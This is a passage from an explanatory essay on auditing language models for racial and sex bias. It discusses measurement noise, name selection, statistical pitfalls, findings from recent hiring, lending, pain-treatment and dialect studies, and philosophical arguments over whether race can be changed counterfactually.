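Auditors can reduce this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero. Gao and colleagues did so and describe the resulting decisions as deterministic, which may be too confident. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent the same request three times at temperature zero to a model on their own machine and got two different decisions. They attribute this to how the hardware groups and rounds its calculations.

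A better precaution is to submit the same input again and measure how often the answer changes. This rate is called the noise floor. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, measured it in an audit of how models assess patients in pain. They also controlled the seed, a number that sets a model's random choices. For Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, changing only the seed changed the decision about giving a strong opioid 17.9 per cent of the time. Changing the patient's stated race or sex as well raised this to 19.3 per cent.

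An auditor who had only the second figure might wrongly report that a patient's identity changes one decision in five. Nearly all of those decisions would have changed even if the identity had stayed the same. When Young and Matthews kept the seed fixed and changed only the identity, 5.7 per cent of decisions changed.

Noise of this kind favours neither name on average, so it doesn't create a paired effect. But it inflates any count of changed decisions and can hide a small effect.

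### How many names

Repeating the calls averages out the noise but not the peculiarities of individual names. A model may respond to "Greg Baker" in some way that has nothing to do with his being white. Suppose names within a racial group differ in their effects with a standard deviation of τ, and the auditor uses m names per group. Even with unlimited calls, the difference between two groups has a standard error of

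√(2τ² / m)

If τ is 2 percentage points, two names per group leave an error of 2 points, and twenty names reduce it to about 0.6.

Young and Matthews found that Gemma seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men, but the gap varied between the two white men's names they used. The other groups scored 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker on a scale of 0 to 10, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man's name, they might have reported that the model takes minority patients' pain more seriously. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be noise.

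Gao and colleagues drew names at random from published lists for each pair, which reduces the influence of any one name. But they calculated their margins of error by resampling job postings, not names, so their intervals don't account for how the result might change with a different list.

### Six groups and a misleading ratio

Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to test decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote profiles with no demographic content and submitted each under six names, a male and a female name for each of three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). They sent every version in a separate call. Three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made a total of 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026. Each answer contained a yes-or-no decision and a score. The researchers also varied the instructions, telling the model to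 decide at once, to reason first or to imagine a panel discussion.

With six groups, an obvious measure of disparity is the spread, the highest score minus the lowest, but noise can inflate it. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues divided the spread by the typical difference between two runs of the same input, and interpreted the resulting ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. They later proved that noise alone would be expected to produce a ratio nearly that high.

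Dice show why. The difference between two dice averages about 1.9. The gap between the highest and lowest of six dice averages about 4.1, although none of them is loaded. More draws give more chances of an extreme value. For k independent draws from any distribution with a finite mean, the expected spread is

E[R_k] = ∫ [ 1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k ] dx

where F(x) is the probability that a single draw falls at or below x. A point x lies inside the spread unless all k draws fall below it or all fall above it. The bracket is the probability that neither happens, and adding this up over every x gives the expected length. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the spread averages 2.534σ for six draws and 1.128σ for two. The ratio is 2.25, without any disparity at all.

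Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model accepts one application in ten at random, six answers are 2.6 times as likely as two to include a disagreement.

The remedy is to compare the spread across the six groups with the spread of six noisy answers to an identical input, which Morla and colleagues estimated from repeated calls. This correction reduced the number of combinations of model, task and instructions that appeared to exceed the noise from 32 of 40 to 10. Morla and colleagues discount those 10 because the models' answers hardly varied between calls, so the spread across groups was being divided by a number close to zero.

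A small effect might still lower the same group's results on many profiles without widening the spread much. To look for this, Morla and colleagues shuffled the six group labels within each profile, recalculated the group averages, and repeated this 10,000 times. If the labels make no difference, the real averages should look like those from a typical shuffle.

In four of 34 combinations, scores differed significantly between name groups even after a correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and three involved Claude models. White men's names scored lowest each time, 1.44 to 2.67 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. When Haiku reasoned first, Black men's names scored lowest. That gap, 4.54 points, was the largest in the study but narrowly missed significance.

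The decisions themselves showed little difference between groups. By a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. One of the 34 combinations fell short. In that one, Sonnet was told to decide at once and accepted 50.0 per cent of applications with white men's names and 64.6 per cent of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 0.77. Each rate comes from 48 decisions, two for each of 24 profiles, so the difference is 24 acceptances against 31. The rule doesn't account for chance.

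Morla and colleagues trust the direction more than the individual tests, because white men's names came last on both the 12 original hiring profiles and 12 added later. They calculate a p-value of 0.028 by multiplying one-sixth by one-sixth, which is right only if they had predicted in advance that white men would come last. The probability that the same group, whichever it is, comes last both times by chance is one in six, so the direction is better treated as a hypothesis for the next study.

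### From penalties to reversals

Early name audits of language models mostly found the same bias that Bertrand and Mullainathan had found in employers. In *What's in a Name?*, which first circulated in 2024, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 for advice about a named person, such as what to offer for her bicycle, how likely she was to win an election, or what salary to propose. They ran each combination of 42 prompts and 40 names 100 times, for 168,000 responses.

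White men's names generally got the most favourable numbers and Black women's names the least. GPT-4 suggested a much lower opening offer for a car or a bicycle when the seller had a Black name. The basketball predictions were the consistent exception and favoured Black players. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two other models gave broadly similar results.

Later, larger hiring audits gave less uniform results. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) randomly assigned names to about 361,000 invented résumés, and according to Morla and colleagues, the disparities it found varied in direction. In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o scored Asian résumés significantly higher, while Llama 3.3 70B scored them lower, especially in finance.

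*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé without a name. Without that version, a comparison of two names can't show whether one raised the score or the other lowered it, and it shows no difference if both moved the score equally. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. Names from all three groups raised the scores a Claude model gave two well-qualified résumés.

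Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the experiments on employers. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they made four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate in the 24,024 pairs should get a phone interview. The table gives the results for two families of models.

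| Model | Released | Callback rate for white names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | July 2024 | −3.01 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | November 2024 | −0.16 points (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white name in 953 pairs and the Black name in 443. This gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among Fortune 500 employers in 2022. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those nine results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

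Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training, meant to make models behave acceptably, first overcorrected the old pattern and then came closer to neutral, but they did not test this explanation. The idea of a change between generations also depends on a single model from 2023, and the two Llama models in the table came out only four months apart. Still, the result for Llama 3.1 8B has some independent support. Morla and colleagues tested that model on hiring with different profiles, and white men's names also scored lowest.

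Results in medicine have changed in a similar way. According to Young and Matthews, the Q-Pain paper, which introduced a set of written cases about pain treatment, had found differences by race and sex in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In November 2026, Young and Matthews gave 50 of those cases and six of their own to 17 models in 24 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Each patient was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. In half the tests on the Q-Pain cases, the prompt stated the patient's race and sex, and in the other half it gave a name instead. Young and Matthews compared every group with white men on the same case.

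None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the whole set. Six remained significant when each configuration was corrected separately. All six came from prompts that stated the patient's race, and in each a Black patient got a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids than a white man. The largest difference in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases was 0.17 points out of 10.

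The models differed from one another far more. For a white man with a stated identity, the share of answers recommending the high dose ranged from 6 to 93 per cent across models.

### Why the studies disagree about direction

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models, but similar models can also produce different results on different tasks. Salinas and colleagues found that two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, gave less favorable numbers for Black names when asked for advice. Gao and colleagues tested closely related models on résumé screening and found either a small advantage for Black names or no clear difference. A stereotype about wealth could affect the price a model suggests for a bicycle without affecting whether it recommends an interview. The basketball result is consistent with this, because the direction of the difference changed with the stereotype.

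The rest of the prompt also affects the results. When Salinas and colleagues included a car's market value, the suggested offers became almost identical for all names. Adding description without a number had mixed effects. For a house, it created a racial gap that had not been there, and GPT-4's explanations sometimes included the assumption that the white seller lived in a more expensive area.

Young and Matthews had a related problem in a pilot. When the case included the patient's own pain rating, the four models copied it in 61 to 100 per cent of their answers. Race could then have almost no influence on the answers, so a finding of no difference would have meant very little. They removed the ratings before the main study. Prompts with too little detail can also mislead. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias worked on simple prompts but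 failed once the prompts contained realistic detail.

The result may also depend on the form of answer requested. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) reported that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, asking for a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates.

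They found no such reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Black names got slightly higher ratings in hiring, by 0.047 points, about half the difference Lukk had reported. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. This effect was at least as large as any effect of race or sex they measured on rankings, but the data couldn't establish that it was larger.

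Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in their rankings, which the earlier study had not, and this difference could matter. When the four candidates' applications were identical except for a racially distinctive name or a hobby, the models tied them every time. When the models were asked afterwards what such a request was for, 89 per cent of their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings of candidates with different qualifications, where the purpose was less obvious.

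They also nearly reported a false reversal. With reworded instructions, Black names seemed to do worse by 0.32, but the smaller sample used for this check had Black names on weaker applications. On shared applications, the difference attributable to the wording was about 0.01. Because the applications were no longer properly paired, the check had lost its protection against the confounding that affects ordinary records.

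Bias tests can also disagree about which models are more biased. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests to ten models. The tests detected bias but generally ranked the models differently. They agreed on the ranking only for age bias, and that agreement did not hold under the paper's stricter checks.

Chance alone probably explains some reversals. If a model really favours Black names by half a point, and audits estimate this gap with a standard error of one point, nearly a third of audits will find that the model favours white names.

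### What a positive and a null result establish

Suppose an audit of the bank's model uses many names from each group, keeps everything else identical, measures the noise, and finds a 3-point advantage for white names that remains after correction. The auditor can then say that switching to the white names caused this version of the model, with these instructions, to accept more of these applications. Income or postcode can't explain the gap, since neither changed. The result shows cue sensitivity, the second of the four claims about the bank.

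She can't yet say that the model responded to race, because names also signal class, age and other things. She also can't say that it has an internal quantity that sorts applicants by race.

The 3 points may not apply to the bank's real customers either. A name can most easily change a decision that was already close, so the result depends on how many borderline cases the auditor wrote. In AgentFairBench, Haiku approved 93.8 per cent of the loan applications that Morla and colleagues had designed to be borderline, while Llama 3.1 8B approved 56.0 per cent, so there was much less room for a name to change Haiku's decisions. To measure the effect on actual lending, an auditor has to test applications that resemble the ones the bank receives.

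A null result means little unless the auditor states how large an effect it rules out. Suppose the 90 disagreements in 1,000 pairs had split 45 to 45. The estimated effect would be zero, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from about −1.6 to +1.6 percentage points. By the usual standard, the auditor could then claim that the average effect is smaller than 2 points, but not that it is smaller than 1. With only 100 pairs, the interval would be about three times as wide, and "no significant difference" would be compatible with a gap larger than the one Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers.

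By this standard, Young and Matthews found that 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases were smaller than a quarter of a point. For offers of an opioid, they needed a margin of 16 percentage points to cover every comparison. Their evidence against a racial difference is therefore much stronger for the ratings than for the treatment, which matters more to the patient. Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty of the size Lukk had reported in hiring, but their data on lending and triage were too imprecise to show whether there was a penalty.

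Even a tight limit applies only to the average over the cases, names and settings tested. A model might favour Black names for junior jobs and white names for senior ones, and the two effects could cancel out. It might ignore names but respond to a dialect or a college, and finding such untested cues requires a different kind of search. A bank that later changes the model's instructions or switches on a reasoning mode would also need a new test. When Young and Matthews compared two copies of Gemma 3 12B, run on different software and at different numerical precision, one recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often than the other. They found no change in the differences between patient groups, but they had to audit both copies to learn that.

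## Whether a name or a dialect stands for race

The bank's auditor can call a 3-point advantage for white names a response to race only if her test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the concept she claims it measures.

A common check is to signal race in several ways and compare the effects. If a model responds to race, then a name, a dialect and an explicit statement that all point to a Black applicant should change its answers in similar ways. If they don't, the model is responding to something other than race in at least one case. The auditor also needs to check that a Black name and a white name change the answers differently. If both have the same effect, she may only be measuring the effect of adding a name.

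### What else a name signals

Morla and colleagues showed four models and ten volunteers each of the 30 names they had used in AgentFairBench, with no application attached. They asked what race, gender and social status each name suggested and how familiar it was. The models and the volunteers identified the intended race every time.

Their answers about social status varied much more. One model rated 93 per cent of the Black names as lower status, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rated none that way. The volunteers rated Black names as lower status 56 per cent of the time. Neither the models nor the volunteers rated any white name as lower status. If the first model penalised Black names in hiring, it might be responding to apparent poverty, but that explanation would be less convincing for Qwen.

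The volunteers also found Black names less familiar than white ones (3.01 against 3.95 on a five-point scale). They assumed 95 per cent of the time that a person with a Hispanic name was born abroad. Morla and colleagues therefore don't attribute any of their results for Hispanic names to race.

Ease of pronunciation could also have affected the results. The volunteers rated Black names easier to pronounce than white names, with averages of 4.89 and 4.60. Morla and colleagues had expected white names to be the easiest, and so had assumed that pronunciation couldn't explain why white men's names scored lowest in the hiring tests. The hardest name was Geoffrey Schroeder, so they removed everyone called Schroeder and recalculated the four significant results. The direction held in three of them, and the gap grew in two, which is weak evidence that pronunciation was not the cause.

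An auditor could try to separate race from status by choosing Black and white names that people rate as equal in status. But as Qwen's ratings show, a model may not associate the same things with a name as people do, so she would have to check whether the model also rates them as equal.

A model that associates a name with high status may not use that association when it makes a decision. Abdullah X (2026) tested this in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, using surnames from Chile, where some surnames are concentrated in wealthy families. He gave eight models ten elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones. To measure association, he had each model divide 100 points of probability among universities of different prestige and among types of secondary school. Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 more points on the high-status options for elite surnames than for common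 ones. All eight models also put more points on the high-status options for elite surnames than for rare ones, so rarity couldn't explain the association.

He then gave the models matched profiles of candidates for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. For Gemini and four other models, he could rule out an average difference of more than a tenth of a standard deviation between elite and common surnames. Across the eight models, those with stronger associations did not reliably show larger effects on decisions, although eight models are too few to estimate that relationship well. The main profiles also included instructions for weighting the evidence, which left little room for a surname to affect the decision, but a smaller set without those instructions also showed no significant advantage for elite surnames.

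This weakens the argument that a racial gap must really be about status, because a model may associate Black names with poverty without ever using that association. It also weakens the argument from the name ratings in AgentFairBench, because a model that can identify the race behind every name when asked may not use race to decide who gets a job.

### Four ways of signalling the same race

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several racial cues. They sent 14.8 million prompts to three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2). In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor about some symptoms, what salary to request for a job, or whether an employer was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose correct answer didn't depend on the user's race. The models had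 to reply with "yes", "no" or a number.

The prompts signalled race in four ways:

- A note told the model the user's first name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three published lists.
- A similar note stated the user's race, and often their gender.
- GPT-5 nano rewrote the question in African American English, the dialect that many Black Americans speak, and a native speaker reviewed the results.
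- The prompt began with an earlier chatbot conversation by a Black or white user, from one of two datasets.

For each question, Tonneau and colleagues subtracted the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. They then correlated the changes under one cue with the changes under another. A correlation of 1 means the changes followed the same pattern across questions, and 0 means they had no linear relationship.

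| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists, same race | 0.99 |
| Conversations from different datasets, same race | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit statements, same race | 0.84 |
| Conversations and other cues, same race | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues, same race | 0.49 |
| All comparisons of different cues for the same race | 0.66 |
| Black and white versions of the same cue | 0.98 |

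How the prompt signalled race made more difference than which race it signalled. If the cues measured a response to race, the last figure should be lower than the one above it. Explicit statements separated the races best, but even there the correlation between Black and white versions was 0.89.

The correlation of 0.99 between name lists might seem to show that names measure race reliably. But Black and white names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other, so nearly all of the change must come from something they share, such as the note that introduces them. To see how little is left for race, write the change in an answer as s + d for a Black name and s − d for a white one. Here s is the part that both names share and d is the part that depends on race. If s and d are unrelated across questions, the correlation between the two sets of changes is

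( Var(s) − Var(d) ) / ( Var(s) + Var(d) )

where Var, the variance, measures how much a quantity differs from question to question. A correlation of 0.98 means that d accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation.

The format of the prompts may also explain some of the other figures. Names and explicit statements both appeared in a note, which could have made their effects look alike. Dialect was the only cue that changed the wording of the question, so its low correlation with the others may have little to do with race. A better test of agreement between cues would subtract the white result from the Black result on each question and compare those differences across cues.

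Correlations also can't detect a penalty that is the same everywhere. If a model took $1,000 off every suggested salary when the user had a Black name, the correlation between the salaries suggested for Black and white names would still be 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for white users, for each cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three kinds of question, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. Names and earlier conversations generally produced ratios close to 1, while dialect and explicit statements often didn't.

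An auditor who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the bias 32.4 per cent of the time. Tonneau and colleagues count these cases as errors, but the majority may be wrong. Some of the reversals may also be too small to matter. With up to a million prompts for one cue and one kind of question, a study can detect that a ratio is slightly above or below 1. Dialect had its largest effects in OLMo, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92.

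### Did the models infer the user's race?

The disagreement may be partly because some cues gave the models little information about race. To test this, Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and asked them to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, Llama and GPT-5.2 classified the user correctly over 99 per cent of the time, and OLMo did so 65 per cent of the time. With Black first names, Llama answered "Black" for between 5 and 11 per cent of prompts, depending on the list of names, and GPT-5.2 for between 9 and 36 per cent. With African American English, Llama gave that answer 14.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 9.7 per cent. Earlier conversations almost never led the models to answer "Black".

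These rates are far below the perfect score in AgentFairBench, but the tests differed. Morla and colleagues gave their models only a full name to classify, such as Lakisha Washington. Tonneau and colleagues used first names alone, placed them beside a question about something else, and allowed the model to answer "unknown". A model may well be able to identify the race a name suggests without doing so when it gives medical advice. As Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge, neither kind of question shows what the model represents internally, because the classification is itself an output.

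The researchers also tested whether the models' answers varied with the race the prompt signalled or the race the model inferred. The inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of the nine cases, and the signalled race in none. GPT-5.2's salary suggestions differed by $1,239 between users it classified as Black and users it classified as white, but by only $238 between users whose prompts signalled those races. This fits the idea that a cue matters when the model infers race from it. However, the researchers did not control which prompts led to which inference, so something else about those prompts could have affected both the inference and the salary.

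The reading level of the prompt predicted the answers in all nine cases. Tonneau and colleagues measured it with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates a school grade from the length of sentences and words. Rewriting a question in African American English lowered its grade level, and adding an earlier conversation raised it. Answers to these prompts could therefore differ partly because the text is simpler or more complicated.

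OLMo is the clearest example because it never classified a user as Black on the basis of dialect, yet its answers changed more with dialect than those of the other two models. An auditor who saw only that change might attribute it to race, although nothing in OLMo's outputs suggests that it associated the dialect with Black people.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people really use, checking what else each one changes, and reporting the results separately. For the bank, this would mean separate figures for names, colleges and the dialect of any personal statement. A single average across all the cues would depend on how many of each kind the auditor happened to include.

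### Dialect without any mention of race

Studies of dialect have produced some of the strongest evidence of racial stereotypes in language models, and also some of the hardest to interpret. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a technique in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English translation of each. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

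They put each text t into a sentence v(t), such as "a person who says t tends to be", and measured the probability that the model would continue with a particular adjective x. For n pairs of texts, the association between the adjective and the dialect is

(1/n) × Σ log( P(x | v(African American English text)) / P(x | v(standard English text)) )

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.2 per cent after the first text and 0.1 per cent after the second, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with African American English. Hofmann and colleagues also used tweets in the two dialects that weren't translations of each other, because people who speak differently may also write about different things. The results were largely the same.

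The researchers tested 12 models, from versions of GPT-2 to GPT-4. They took the adjectives from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. For GPT-2 and two other families of models, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". People in the 1933 and 1951 studies had put all three among their top five for African Americans.

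The dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. They matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs, and how strongly they associated an occupation with the dialect accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in prestige. In a trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. A real case would include other evidence, which might reduce the dialect's effect.

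To check whether these results concern race or only unusual grammar, Hofmann and colleagues tested other dialects, including Appalachian English, and texts with random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard text could adequately explain the stereotypes. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" (about to), also triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly. Some of the associations are also specific to stereotypes about Black Americans. The models linked the dialect with jobs such as singer, musician and comedian, which an association with poverty or lack of education wouldn't explain. These findings are better evidence of a link to race than a name test usually provides.

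Mentioning race explicitly and using the dialect led to opposite results. When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives the models most associated with them were all favourable, such as "brilliant". For texts in African American English, the top adjectives were all unfavourable. The researchers concluded that the models were still racist at a deeper level and that later training had hidden this. As evidence, they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while those for the dialect stayed near −1.1.

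Alternatively, a model might learn one set of associations with the phrase "African American" and a separate set with the dialect, without any internal quantity that connects both to race. Training that discourages insults about named groups would then improve the first set and leave the second unchanged, which matches the comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The second set could have come from the training text, since, as Hofmann and colleagues note, the web contains mocking imitations of Black speech. Either explanation would be bad for a defendant who speaks the dialect, but only the earlier explanation requires the model to have a general representation of race.

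The favourable answers about African Americans also don't appear in every study. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same method and found that every model's adjectives for African Americans were unfavourable on average, even when the prompt named the group.

The unfavourable response to the dialect has held up better. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave the same pairs of tweets to three newer models, from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The standard English versions scored higher on positive traits, such as intelligence, and lower on negative ones, such as rudeness. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, and grew when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap grew by 52 per cent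 on average. Some of Meta's other Llama models did not show this increase.

The pattern of traits suggests that the models were partly responding to the language itself. The gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which a reader might judge from the wording of a tweet. They were smallest for determination, even though Kondapally and colleagues included determination and laziness because of old stereotypes about Black and white Americans. The researchers also asked the models to rate the tweet, not its author. Still, when DeepSeek-V3 compared the tweets side by side, it also gave clearly different ratings for laziness and stupidity.

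Kondapally and colleagues report that naming the dialects in a side-by-side comparison widened the gap for two models, and they present this as contrary to the earlier work. The two experiments are less comparable than this suggests, because Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet with its dialect, while Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans. A model could treat a dialect label as a comment on the writer's grammar rather than the writer's race.

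Models may also simply assign a lower probability to text in African American English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six models rated a standard English continuation as more likely even after a passage in African American English. In a multiple-choice test, Gemma 3 was an exception and chose the matching dialect 63 per cent of the time. A model that treats the dialect as abnormal text might rate it as less articulate without associating it with any group of people.

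It also matters who wrote the dialect. The tweets came from real users, but GPT-5 nano wrote the dialect in the 14.8 million prompts. One of its versions begins "I done had unexplained weight loss". *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), which tests housing decisions, also uses machine-written sentences for two Nigerian varieties of English. It acknowledges that these sentences reflect what a model has learned about those varieties. Native speakers can review the text and remove mistakes, but if the writing model exaggerates a dialect, an auditor could be measuring the response to an imitation that few people would recognise as their own speech.

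### Can anyone change only a person's race?

The problem so far is that names and dialects carry information besides race. Some philosophers and social scientists see a more basic problem, because they think nothing would be left to call race once everything else was removed.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make this argument with a well-known case about sex and also apply it to race. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied to its graduate school and 35 per cent of the women. Within individual departments, the gap disappeared or slightly favoured women. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

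The computer scientist Judea Pearl analyses this case with a diagram in which a person's sex S affects their choice of department D, and both affect admission A:

D = f(S)
A = g(S, D)

To measure the direct effect of sex on admissions, one changes the applicant's sex and keeps the department fixed. If everyone applied to mathematics, for instance, the direct effect would be any difference in admissions when the same forms said "female" instead of "male". An auditor who changes the name on a loan application and keeps the postcode does much the same thing.

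This calculation assumes modularity, which means that each arrow in the diagram stands for a separate mechanism that one can alter or block without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this assumption is false for sex. In their view, part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people expect men to do mathematics and steer women elsewhere. The choice of department therefore helps make sex the social category it is, rather than simply being an effect of sex. They call such a feature constitutive.

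They draw a comparison with religion. Suppose someone wanted to know how being Catholic affects a person's chances of getting a job, apart from attending Mass, accepting the authority of the Pope and believing in the resurrection. One can easily find a Catholic who doesn't go to Mass and see how an employer treats her. But if all Catholics gave up all of these practices and beliefs, it is unclear what "Catholic" would mean, or why we should expect it to affect employers as it does now.

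They also argue that a purely physical definition can't explain why discrimination is a special kind of wrong. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be acting unfairly, but out of a personal quirk. If society treated people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics and directed them into other careers, rejecting them would be more like sex discrimination, because those social practices would have changed what it meant to have such earlobes.

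This implies that a name test of the bank's model could miss the most important part of the problem. Suppose that segregation has pushed most Black residents of a city into a few postcodes. If living there is part of what being Black means in that city, then a model that lowers scores for those postcodes acts on race, even if changing the names has no effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that deciding whether such a decision is wrongful requires a moral theory as well as an account of what the racial category is.

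Their argument about the phrase "race alone" is persuasive, but it gives an auditor little guidance. They explicitly do not discuss how to decide which features are constitutive of race. If income, schooling and credit history are all part of race, almost any accurate lending model acts on race, and saying that a model does so no longer distinguishes it from others.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply similar reasoning to a standard known as counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and others proposed in 2017. A prediction Ŷ meets this standard if, for a person with features x and race a, and for every other race a′ and every possible prediction y,

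P( Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a )

The arrow means setting race, A, to a given value in a causal model, and U stands for background facts that stay the same. Changing race can also change other features in the model. If race influences schooling, for example, the imagined person may have a different school record too. The prediction should have the same probability either way.

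A name test requires less, because it changes only the name. Morla and colleagues make the same distinction and claim only to have changed a signal on the surface of an application. But auditors sometimes make stronger claims about their results, such as "this applicant would have got the loan if she had been white".

Kasirzadeh and Smart question whether it makes sense to imagine changing a person's race and nothing else about them. They distinguish three views of race. If race is a biological trait, such a change might make sense, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. And if race is a product of history and power, one can't separate it from the circumstances that gave it meaning.

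They also point out that someone has to decide which imagined world to compare with the real one. Suppose the bank's model refuses Lakisha Washington. It would still refuse her if only her name were changed to Emily Walsh, but would approve her if her postcode were also changed to one where more white people live. Would she have got the loan if she had been white? That depends on whether she would still have lived at the same address, which we can't learn from the bank's model.

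Kusner and others had anticipated some of this and replied that an experiment can change how people perceive someone's race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the reply because there is no agreed perception of race either. This seems too strong as an objection to testing a model. An auditor can replace one name with another and compare the numbers the model returns, even if no one has settled what race is. The disagreement matters when she describes a change in those numbers as an effect of race.

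### Bundles and signals

In 2016 the political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow compared race to a bundle of sticks, which include skin colour, ancestry, dialect, neighbourhood and social status. A researcher can't vary race as a whole, but she can often vary one element of it. She can show a decision-maker a racial cue, as in a name test, or compare members of the same group who differ in one element. At the bank, she could submit applications that all have Black names and change only the postcode.

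On this view, a name and a dialect are different components of race and may have different effects, so the differing results between cues in the 14.8 million prompts don't necessarily mean the measurement failed. It would be a mistake to measure the effect of one component and report it as the effect of race as a whole.

Sen and Wasow agree with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that race is more than a single trait, but they disagree about whether one can study its elements separately. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would object that an element may mean something different without the others that usually accompany it. For example, a distinctively Black name on an application from a rich white suburb may not have the effect it has elsewhere.

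An auditor can test a model for this by trying each name with each postcode and checking whether the effect of the name stays the same. If white names have a 1-point advantage in one postcode and a 7-point advantage in another, a single figure for names would be misleading, and she should report both. This is easier to test in a trained model than in society. If all women began to study mathematics, people's ideas about women would change, whereas changing a thousand names in a model's inputs leaves its weights unchanged. Modularity may fail for the social world that produced the training data, but the auditor can still change the model's inputs one at a time.

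The philosopher Naftali Weinberger defends such experiments in another way. He points out that many tests for discrimination manipulate a signal of race rather than race itself. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, changed the names on résumés. We can understand that change, and its effect on employers, even if changing a person's race makes no sense.

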